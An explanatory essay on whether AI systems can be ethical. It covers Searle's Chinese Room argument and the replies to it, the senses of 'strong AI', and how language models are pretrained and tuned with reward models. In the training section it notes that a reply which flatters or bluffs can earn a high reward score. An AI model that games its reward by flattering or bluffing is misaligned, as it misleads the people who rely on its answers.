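# Can AI systems be taught ethics, and what does "strong AI" mean in that debate?

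## Programs, trained models, minds and moral agents

Machine ethics studies whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can themselves behave ethically, and how people might build them to do so. It is the smaller branch of AI ethics. The larger branch, as *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) describes it, concerns how developers should act so that their machines do little harm. Writers on the subject mostly use "ethics" and "morality" interchangeably, and the two words mean the same here. For example, the field is called machine ethics, but the machines its researchers hope to build are called artificial moral agents.

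People outside the field often say that a machine cannot be ethical until we have "strong AI". The phrase has two meanings, so the claim depends on which one they intend.

### Two readings of the remark

Some speakers use "strong AI" to mean a machine with a mind, one that understands what people tell it and has beliefs and wants of its own. The term comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who used it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He argued against that thesis with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. These speakers apply his term to the machine rather than the thesis.

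Most people now use "strong AI" to mean a machine that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, also called "human-level AI" or "general AI". The safety engineer John McDermid wrote about this kind of AI in *Self-driving cars*, a 2019 article in The Conversation on whether a car could choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. He argued that self-driving cars run on AI that does one narrow task, and that a car would need general AI to make an ethical decision. He explained general AI as the ability to converse, enjoy music, find things funny or make moral judgements. Because this list already includes moral judgement, his conclusion follows by definition, and the article gives little independent reason to think that a machine needs general ability before it can make ethical decisions.

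Some items on the list have also held up better than others. McDermid thought that general AI would probably not exist in our lifetime. By 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, language models could write college-level essays and pass exams used to screen applicants to graduate and law schools. These abilities don't settle whether any of the models enjoys music.

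Those exam results are relevant if the remark is about ability, but they settle nothing if it is about minds. Searle granted from the start that a program's answers might be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and argued that the program could still lack understanding. A system could also have a mind but fall far short of human-level ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible robot with the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog but no understanding of language.

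People who work on the subject sometimes switch between the two meanings of "strong AI" without saying so. Alejandro Rosas, who contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, expects AI to reach the status of a person once it has human-level intelligence, which Rosas defines as the ability to have knowledge in any domain of facts. That may be so, but the step from knowing a great deal to being a person needs an argument, and the phrase "strong AI" makes that easy to overlook.

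### Programs and minds

A program, in Searle's sense, is a set of formal rules for handling symbols, where "formal" means only that whoever follows the rules can identify the symbols "entirely by their shapes". For example, in 1948 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computing, described a chess program he had written for a "paper machine", a series of simple steps in ordinary language that a person carries out by hand. The person needs to know nothing about chess. Given a string such as "N-QB7", they work through the steps and produce another string. Someone watching the board might think the operator was playing a good game, even though the operator might not know there was a game at all. Turing had written similar instructions for the clerks who worked on German ciphers during the Second World War, and they did not need to know what their calculations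 were for either.

This definition doesn't require electronics. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in detail how to make a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. The definition also leaves out meaning. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will print "4", but in Searle's view the machine has no idea that "4" means four, or that it means anything.

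Turing's best-known proposal, the 1950 Turing test, sets such worries aside. It holds that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human in a typed conversation, where the judge sees only the replies and not how the machine produced them. A similar test for ethics could put moral questions to a machine and a person and ask judges to tell the answers apart. People who care about ability may find this a reasonable start, though a humanlike answer can still be a bad one. The result will be irrelevant to anyone who thinks ethics requires a mind.

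Searle thinks programs cannot supply intentionality, the property of being about something. The word has little to do with doing things on purpose. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. A thought can also be about something that doesn't exist, such as Harry Potter. Some mental states lack intentionality, and Searle's examples are anxiety and depression that have no particular object. Intentionality matters for ethics because much of moral life seems to depend on it. To keep a promise because a friend is relying on you, you need a state of mind that is about the friend.

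People speak of machines as if they had minds, saying for example that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended such talk and wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that people lend their own intentionality to their tools, so a thermostat's reading is about the temperature only because somebody uses it that way. He thought any theory that implies thermostats literally have beliefs is false. Much of the later argument over machines is about whether a complex enough machine would have intentionality of its own, as people do, or only what its users lend it, as a thermostat does.

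Functionalism is the main philosophical view on the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Similarly, a thing is a doorstop because it holds a door open. If functionalism is right, a computer whose states played the right roles would have thoughts.

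"Having a mind" can mean having beliefs and desires or having conscious experience. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes two views of how these are related. On one view, a system has beliefs and desires if it has states that represent how the world is and how it ought to be, so it can have them without being conscious. On the other, a belief or desire must feel like something to the system, so having one requires consciousness. Two people who agree that ethics requires a mind may therefore disagree about whether it requires consciousness.

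### Training a language model

The AI programs that Searle had in mind in 1980 used knowledge that programmers had put into them. One group at Yale, for instance, gave its program for answering questions about stories a representation of what people ordinarily know about restaurants. A present-day language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is instead produced by training, using software that its developers write.

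The first is pretraining. The developers gather a very large body of text, trillions of words for the biggest models, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model is in effect an enormous formula that takes in a sequence of tokens, multiplies and adds numbers through many layers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

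Suppose the text contains the sentence "She found his wallet and gave it back to its owner." The software feeds the model everything up to the last word and looks up the probability p that the model assigned to "owner". The penalty is −ln p, which is about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The software then calculates, for every parameter, whether a tiny increase or decrease would reduce the penalty, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this across the whole collection.

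This text includes advice columns, court judgments, novels and family quarrels, and a model that predicts them well must have learned regularities in how people praise and blame each other, even if nobody has marked any of the text as morally right or wrong. It learns the regularities of fraud and abuse just as readily, because the penalty measures only how well it predicts the text.

A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The second stage, post-training, trains it to answer, and this is where developers most directly shape its conduct. They usually begin by having people write example requests with good replies, including refusals and tactful answers to awkward questions. They then train the model on these examples with the same next-token procedure.

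Next, the model produces two replies to the same request and a human rater picks the better one. The developers use a large number of these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. In the usual method, if reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A leads by one point.

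The scores are used in reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version, because otherwise training tends to produce strange replies that score well but read badly. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, that check can replace the reward model. Moral questions have no such check. The score estimates the raters' approval, which is used as a measure of the reply's quality, so a reply that flatters or bluffs may earn both approval and a high score.

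People choose the texts, write the examples and draw up the instructions for raters, but nobody writes the model's rules by hand, such as a line of code telling it to refuse one request and grant another. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (2020), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), locates the working logic of such systems in their trained layers, which quickly become too complex for people to analyse, and not in the code. The MIT Press Reader's *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI* argues that we cannot hardwire ethical laws into machine learning any more than we can hardwire ethics into children. The comparison is fair in that neither has a place where one could write the law down. It is weaker in other respects, because a developer can adjust every parameter of a model, which no parent can do to a child, and can also put hand-written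 filters around it.

A trained model is still a program in Searle's sense. It consists of multiplications and additions on numbers that stand for tokens, and a person who didn't know the language could carry them out by hand, as Turing's chess operator did, given enough paper and an enormous amount of time. The rules now come from training, whereas in 1980 a programmer would have written them.

### Agents and patients

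A man kicks a dog for barking. The man is a moral agent because he can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. The dog is a moral patient because its interests matter morally, and the man has wronged it.

If a dog bites someone, few people would say that it acted immorally. Himma explains why in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. People and dogs are both agents because they perform acts, but only people can deliberate on reasons. A tree is not an agent, because growing leaves is not an act.

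What makes something a moral patient is a separate question. SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* reports Tom McClelland's view that it is sentience, the capacity for experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. He says a self-driving car that consciously experienced the road would be a huge scientific event but would not matter morally, while a car with feelings about its destinations might.

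Whether AI systems can learn ethics is a question about moral agency. It differs from the question of whether people could wrong an AI system, which is about moral patienthood. A person can consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other, unless some argument links them. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* considers one possible link, that robust enough agency might make a system a moral patient.

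The two readings of "strong AI" matter again when we ask what moral agency requires. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, quotes Himma's definition of a moral agent as one that can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the paradigm cases. Part of this can be tested, such as whether a system correctly applies the rule against lying. The standard is modest, since the paradigm cases don't include McDermid's crash, where decent people disagree about whom to save. Free choice and understanding are harder to test for, and someone who thinks ethics requires a mind will say a program lacks them. The same survey notes that people currently regard only humans as full ethical agents, partly because humans have consciousness, free will and intentionality.

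*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that both weaker and stronger versions of machine ethics have problems. Weaker versions risk counting a machine as "having an ethics" even if it doesn't reflect or even act, which most people would not accept. Stronger versions require real moral agents, and at present there may be no machines that qualify.

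## "Strong AI" as Searle defined it, and the Chinese Room argument

Searle introduced the term "strong AI" at the start of his 1980 paper, where he asked what computer simulations of human thought could tell us about the mind. He described two answers. The cautious one, which he called weak AI, is that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. For example, a psychologist might think that people follow stories by matching them against memories of similar events. To write this idea as a program, she has to spell out every step, and she can then run the program and compare its answers with people's.

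Strong AI holds that the computer is more than a tool. On this view, Searle wrote, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", which literally understands things and has other mental states. The psychologist's program would then be the explanation of how people follow stories, whereas on the cautious view it only helps her test an explanation.

### A thesis about programs

Strong AI claims both that a computer running the right program understands and that the program explains human understanding. Someone could accept either claim without the other. A program might understand stories by a method that no person uses, in which case it wouldn't explain how people understand them. Or a program might accurately describe how people answer questions about stories without understanding the stories, much as a computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything. The two claims go together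 if thinking is just running the right program, because then anything that runs the program thinks, and describing the program explains what thinking is.

Supporters often use the slogan that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. Searle (1984) argued in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a BBC radio lecture, that on this view a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran the right program, since the same program can run on many kinds of hardware. Supporters of strong AI have to say that the beer cans must have thoughts, not just that they might, because they hold that running the right program is all there is to having thoughts.

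Strong AI in this sense is a thesis, which can be true or false, and not a system that someone could build. It also doesn't depend on how capable a machine is. An engineer could build a machine as capable as a person without accepting strong AI, if she had no opinion about whether the machine had a mind. A researcher would be committed to strong AI if he held that thinking is just running the right program, and that a program for answering questions about restaurants already did a little of it.

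Searle was responding to people who made such claims about the computers of their own day. Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, a founder of AI research, held that machines that could literally think already existed. His colleague Allen Newell held that researchers had discovered that intelligence is a matter of manipulating physical symbols. Searle gave both men credit for meaning this literally, because that made the thesis clear enough to refute.

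### Schank's restaurant stories

Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which he knew better than other work of the kind. Schank's group wanted to simulate how people understand stories, including their ability to answer questions that the story leaves open. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, you will say no, although the story doesn't tell you. In another version, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before he pays, and you will say he ate it.

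People can do this because they know what usually happens in restaurants. Schank's group put this knowledge into the computer as a script, roughly a standard sequence of events such as ordering, eating, paying and leaving. If a story follows the script, the program can fill in the steps the storyteller skipped. It can answer differently if the story departs from the script, as when the man leaves without paying.

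Supporters of strong AI claimed that a machine like this literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle said in a note that he wasn't attributing these claims to Schank, but Schank had come close to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1978 that one of his programs, SAM, understood stories about subjects it had knowledge of. He meant that SAM could build a causal chain representing what happened in the story. This is much less than people ordinarily mean by "understand", and a program could do it without knowing what a hamburger is. By 2015 Schank held that no computer could understand what you tell it.

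Searle thought his objection to Schank's programs applied equally to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which followed typed instructions about simulated blocks; Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist; and any other program that simulates human thought.

### The room

Searle suggested testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory describes. He therefore imagined doing the work of Schank's computer himself. He chose Chinese because he knew none, and wasn't even confident he could tell written Chinese from written Japanese or meaningless squiggles.

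Searle imagines that people lock him in a room and give him a large batch of Chinese writing. Then they give him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He understands the rules, but they identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes. Finally, they give him a third batch, with more English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first two and for choosing which symbols to hand back in response.

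Searle doesn't know it, but the people outside call the first batch of symbols the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call the symbols he hands back the answers, and the English rules the program. He might receive the story of the burned hamburger, with a question about whether the man ate it, and hand back the Chinese for "No, he did not" without knowing that the symbols had anything to do with food.

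Now suppose that the programmers write such good rules, and Searle becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. If you saw only the answers, you would think he was equally good at both languages. But he knows what the English words mean, while with the Chinese he is only matching shapes. Since the same person gives equally good answers in both languages, the quality of the answers can't be what makes the difference between understanding and not understanding.

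Instead of asking about restaurants, the people outside could ask in Chinese whether it is wrong to break a promise to a sick friend. With suitable rules, Searle could give sound advice without knowing that anyone had asked for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two similar cases that predate Searle's. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 students in a stadium translate a Portuguese sentence by passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn only the next day what they have done.

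### What Searle concluded from the room

Searle answered the two claims separately. He rejected the claim that the computer understands by arguing that in the room he has everything the computer has, including the same inputs and outputs and any program you like, and he still understands none of the Chinese. Schank's computer has nothing more than he has in the room, so he concluded that it doesn't understand its stories either, whether they are in Chinese or English.

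The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the reasoning in two steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. Because the thesis covers any system, a single exception is enough to refute it. Many critics object that Searle may be only one part of the system that runs the program.

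Searle's case against the claim that the program explains human understanding is weaker. If he can run the program and understand nothing, the program can't be the whole explanation of understanding. It could still be part of it, since people who understand English might be running a program and doing something else as well. Searle accepted this as an empirical possibility that he hadn't shown to be false, but said nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it. New evidence about how people process language could overturn that 1980 judgement, but his objection to the claim that computers understand doesn't depend on such evidence.

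Searle also addressed an objection about the word "understanding". His critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether somebody understands something is sometimes a matter of decision. Searle agreed. He understood stories in English, to a lesser degree in French, less again in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he needed only clear cases, and he thought his car and his adding machine clearly understood nothing. He put a computer running Schank's program in the same group, rating its understanding at zero rather than partial, like his understanding of German. Critics who think understanding comes in degrees may not accept that the computer is a clear case, so Searle has to use the room to persuade them of that first.

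### The argument in premises

Searle later set out the argument step by step, first in the 1984 lecture and then in a 1990 *Scientific American* article. The version below follows the article, as excerpted in MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015), a philosophy course handout. The argument relies on a distinction between syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) and semantics (what the symbols mean).

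1. Programs are formal. They consist of syntax.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts have semantics, because they are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not the same as semantics, and it is not enough to produce semantics.
4. Therefore, a program is not the same as a mind, and it is not enough to produce one.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If running some program were enough for having a mind, it would also be enough for having contents, since anything with a mind has contents. But a program is only syntax, so syntax would then be enough for contents, which contradicts the third premise.

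Searle took the first premise to be true by definition. A typical rule for a simple computer is to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The rule doesn't specify what the 0 and the 1 stand for, and the user can let them stand for anything. He thought the second premise was an obvious fact. When you think about the last presidential election, words may go through your mind, but they are about the election only because you attach meanings to them. He believed that nearly everyone in the debate accepted his premises, though some of his opponents denied that thoughts have any such meanings.

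The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Searle used the room to support. The man in the room has all the syntax but doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. However, Searle gave more than one account of how the room relates to the premise. In the lecture, he called the premise a conceptual truth and said the room reminds us of something we knew all along. In the excerpts from MIT, he wrote that the room had demonstrated the premise, and then that the premise was "at one level" true by definition.

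If Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, and the argument could do without the room. But Searle's opponents don't have to accept his definitions. Functionalists, for instance, can hold that a symbol has a meaning because of the role it plays in a system, so enough syntax of the right kind would produce semantics. If the premise isn't true by definition, the room is evidence for it, and one case in which a man fails to understand has to support a claim about every possible program. Someone could agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese and still reject that claim.

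Searle also had an argument for the third premise that doesn't depend on what the man understands. Suppose the man gets bored and treats the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window treats them as predictions about the stock market. The symbols and rules are the same in each case, so nothing in them determines whether the symbols are about hamburgers, chess or share prices. This is closer to the kind of support the premise needs, because it is about syntax in general. However, nobody has shown how to read a long Chinese conversation as a sensible game of chess, and a reader who managed it might have added most of the chess through their own interpretation.

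The conclusion covers only what a program can do by itself. A computer is also a physical object that gives off heat, and Searle saw no logical reason why one couldn't give off consciousness too, though he considered this scientifically out of the question. If it did happen, the cause would be the physics of that particular machine, and the same program running on beer cans might not produce consciousness. This wouldn't support strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter.

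### Machines, brains and causal powers

Searle thought that some machines can obviously think, because our bodies and brains are machines and we think. His argument is easily misread as saying that no machine can. He also allowed that people might build a thinking machine. If an engineer copied a human being molecule for molecule, Searle thought the copy would presumably think too, because duplicating the causes can duplicate the effects.

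Searle even said that a digital computer can think, in a trivial sense. You can describe anything as running a program, including the pen on his desk, whose program is "Stay there". Brains run programs in this sense, and brains think. But he denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

Searle did not object to weak AI. He compared computer models of the mind with computer models of the weather or the economy, which are useful although nobody confuses them with what they model. His argument gives no reason to object to a psychologist using a program to model how people make moral judgements. He also set no limit on how well computers could perform. In 1984 he expected them to become much better at simulating human behaviour, and insisted his refutation of strong AI didn't depend on any stage of technology.

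Searle argued that brains have the causal powers to produce a mind and that programs lack them. The 1984 version of the argument adds the premise that brains cause minds, from which Searle inferred that anything else that caused minds would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. It would not have to resemble a brain, just as a diesel engine can match a petrol engine's power but work differently. Martians with only green slime in their heads could have minds, as long as the slime was able to produce them. Searle regarded it as an empirical question whether any chemistry other than ours can do this, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

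Searle thought of the mind as a biological product, like milk. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet, and Searle asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He argued that supporters of strong AI were dualists without realising it. They treated the mind as separate from the body because they thought the brain's physical properties made no difference to it, though they didn't think the mind was made of a special substance. The comparison with milk is persuasive if understanding is a physical product, but less so if understanding is more like addition, since a simulated adding machine gives the same totals as a real one. Searle would reply that neither machine knows what the totals mean.

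Searle didn't say which of the brain's causal powers matter, or how anyone could detect them in something unfamiliar. In his Martian example, he supposes that we conclude the Martians have mental states before we look inside their heads. We would presumably base this on what they said and did, which is evidence he didn't accept from a computer. He treated the two cases differently because we already know that a program produces the computer's answers, and he thought that once we know this, we no longer have any reason to suppose there is a mind behind them.

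## Replies to the Chinese Room argument, and whether it applies to language models

Searle tried the argument out on AI researchers before he published it, and they gave him a surprising variety of answers. In his 1980 paper, he labelled their replies by where he had heard them, such as Berkeley and Yale, and responded to each. The journal printed 27 commentaries alongside the paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Pat Hayes later defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

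### The systems reply

Supporters of the systems reply agree that Searle, as the man in the room, doesn't understand Chinese, but they think the whole system does. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. Supporters reject Searle's premise that he could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. They argue that the system runs the program and Searle is only one part of it, so his lack of understanding, like a computer chip's, doesn't show that the system lacks it.

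Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger". Searle also thought the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. His stomach takes things in, transforms them and produces an output, so one can describe it as running a program, and he saw no principled reason to say that the memorised system understands but the stomach doesn't.

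The stomach example is the weaker of these objections, because Searle's critics don't have to accept that any system with inputs and outputs understands. The philosopher Georges Rey, for instance, sketched a system that, unlike a stomach, perceives, draws inferences and makes decisions based on its goals and its representation of the world.

The memorised rulebook is harder to answer. Some critics respond that memorising the system puts it inside Searle, but it still isn't Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's example that parts of our brains solve equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. So something in a person's head can have an ability that the person lacks.

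David Cole and others have developed this into the virtual mind reply, which suggests that a running program might create a mind distinct from both the operator and the system, much as one games console can run two characters with incompatible personalities. If the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If the program also handled Korean, the Korean answers might come with different memories and a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so Searle's failure to understand them isn't evidence that nobody does. On this version, Searle wrongly assumes that strong AI requires whatever runs the program to understand, when it only requires that running the program creates understanding somewhere.

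Answers about a breakfast Searle never ate wouldn't establish that the room contains a second mind, since a novelist can also invent a breakfast for a character. Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the answers are good, and he was challenging whether good answers are enough. He was right that his critics hadn't given independent evidence for the extra mind. But he claimed to have refuted strong AI, so he had to rule that mind out, and the room shows only that he himself doesn't understand Chinese.

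### The robot reply

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, or heard about them from people who have. Supporters of the robot reply suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could learn by seeing and doing, as a child does. They can accept all Searle's premises, including the one that syntax isn't enough for semantics, but they object that his conclusion doesn't cover the robot, which has causal connections to hamburgers as well as a program.

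Searle took the robot reply as a concession, because strong AI was supposed to be a thesis about programs alone. He also denied that the robot would understand anything. He imagined himself inside it in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, so the camera only gives him more symbols to match.

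The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but thought he was wrong about the robot. Fodor argued that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world. Another kind might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which.

Many philosophers at the time were beginning to think that what a word refers to depends on its causal connections to things. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat, fed a virtual world, could not wonder whether it was in a vat, because its word "vat" would have no connection to real vats. If Putnam is right, Searle could handle a symbol that meant "hamburger" without being able to tell that from the symbol or from introspection. Searle rejected this view and continued to think of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness.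 The disagreement is therefore about what meaning is, and imagining the man in the robot won't resolve it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his instructions without knowing what the robot is doing. Searle isn't guilty of homicide, because he isn't the agent who did it. It doesn't follow that the robot is guilty, since nobody is guilty when an earthquake destroys a city.

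### The brain-simulator reply

Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine a machine whose program simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she listens to a story. They ask how we could deny that the machine understands the story without also denying that she does. They reject the premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics, because they think the right syntax, copied from a brain, would be enough.

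Searle found this an odd proposal from supporters of strong AI, who had claimed that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaced the symbols with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the answers come out at the other end. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought it was clear that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the nerve firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

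Searle's pipe example supports his argument less than the original room did. In the room, he could point out that he didn't understand the symbols. With the pipes he only operates the valves, so we have to rely on the feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things. The inventor Ray Kurzweil points out that brains work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that don't mean anything either.

In another thought experiment, a man named Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. As each one fails, surgeons install an artificial neuron, which Searle controls by radio from his room, following rules that make it release the same chemicals at the same moments as the original. Otto's behaviour never changes. If Searle is right, Otto must eventually stop meaning anything by his words, but it is hard to say when, or whether he would notice. Searle could answer that Otto's understanding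 fades as his living neurons are lost, even though he goes on producing the same sentences. Then Otto could never tell anyone about the loss, and no test of his behaviour could reveal it.

### The intuition pump and the luminous room

Searle's evidence that he wouldn't understand Chinese is that this seems quite obvious to him. In his 1980 commentary, Daniel Dennett called the story an "intuition pump", meaning that it is good at prompting a particular judgement without giving us much reason to trust it. Dennett was criticizing the support for Searle's premises. We picture a man with some paper and a book of rules, but a program that could hold any conversation in Chinese would be vastly more complicated than anything we can picture.

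Dennett also objected to the room's slowness. He argued that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, but the slowness might still explain why the room strikes us as mindless.

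The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar criticism in 1990 with the case of the luminous room. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell held that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the Churchlands' example, a critic moves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that Maxwell's theory is false. He is wrong because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Likewise, a man who shuffles symbols and notices no understanding hasn't shown that symbol processing can't produce it. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room itself doesn't understand Chinese, but rejected its use to support the premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics. Searle can reply that magnets have the power to produce waves, whereas he thought formal symbols had no causal power except to bring about the next step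 of the program.

David Chalmers parodied this view of programs with an argument about cakes. Recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The argument fails because it ignores the baking. Similarly, a program that is only written down is just syntax, but running it on a computer is a physical process with effects. This weakens Searle's premise that programs are purely formal. Searle could answer that a recipe produces a cake only with the right ingredients. Supporters of strong AI, who think the hardware doesn't matter, would then need to explain why minds, unlike cakes, don't depend on what they are made from.

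### The other-minds reply and the lookup table

You know that other people understand Chinese only from how they behave. Supporters of the other-minds reply say that if a computer behaves equally well, you should accept that it understands too. This challenges Searle's premise that he could run the program and produce perfect answers without any understanding. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, at least until we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

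Searle's critics object that he seems to make understanding undetectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if creatures without understanding could behave exactly like creatures with it, natural selection couldn't have favoured understanding. On evolution, Searle could reply that understanding may be how brains produce the behaviour, even if a machine could produce it another way.

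The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers would write out and store every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would pass a one-hour Turing test, but it works like a jukebox, and any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Nobody could build it, because if the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation with 20 turns could go 1,000^20 = 10^60 ways, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Block's argument still holds if the machine can't be built, since it only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

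Block's lookup-table machine supports the claim that behaviour doesn't prove understanding. Two systems could give identical answers, one by looking them up and the other by working them out, so to judge whether a system understands, we need to know something about how it produces its answers. The machine doesn't support the claim that no program could understand, because a program that works out its answers might understand even though the lookup table doesn't. Block was one of the first to make the systems reply to Searle.

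Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a person could follow any formal principles without understanding anything. He wrote that the possibility of two machines giving the same answers by different principles was "not the point at all". People often say, correctly, that a chatbot's good answers don't prove that it understands, but then conclude that it doesn't understand, which needs a further argument.

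### Language models

A language model has to use the same parts to produce many different replies, because its billions of parameters are far too few to store 10^60 conversations. This makes it different from Block's lookup table. Unlike Schank's programs, it also has no hand-written rulebook.

Searle's argument covers any program the man in the room might follow, whoever wrote its rules, and a person could in principle work through a language model's arithmetic by hand. The man still wouldn't know that the conversation was about hamburgers. Many current models also accept images, but an image reaches the model as more numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the room with this kind of input, where a ticker tape prints the digitised output of a video camera.

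The Churchlands, and later Andy Clark, thought Searle was right about programs like Schank's but wrong about connectionist systems, which are networks of many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Today's language models are networks of this general kind. Searle responded to the Churchlands in 1990 by imagining a gym full of people who speak only English and together do the work of the units. None of them understands Chinese. Copeland replied that we can't infer from this whether the whole gym does, so the dispute returns to the systems reply.

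Functionalists agree that a language model is a program but think its internal structure is evidence about whether it understands. If you ask Block's machine for the capital of France and then for its currency, it looks up each answer in a separate table entry, and a programmer could change one entry without affecting the other. A system with a single internal state that stands for France and helps produce both answers is more like a person who knows something about France.

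In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, report finding states of this kind. They used a technique called the Jacobian lens to identify the internal patterns that a model is poised to put into words at a given moment, which they call the J-space. They found that these patterns can carry intermediate steps of reasoning that the model doesn't write out. For example, if you ask for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, France would be an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

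According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. These patterns help cause the model's performance on such tasks. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. So normal conversation is weak evidence that a model has those functions, as we would expect from Block's machine.

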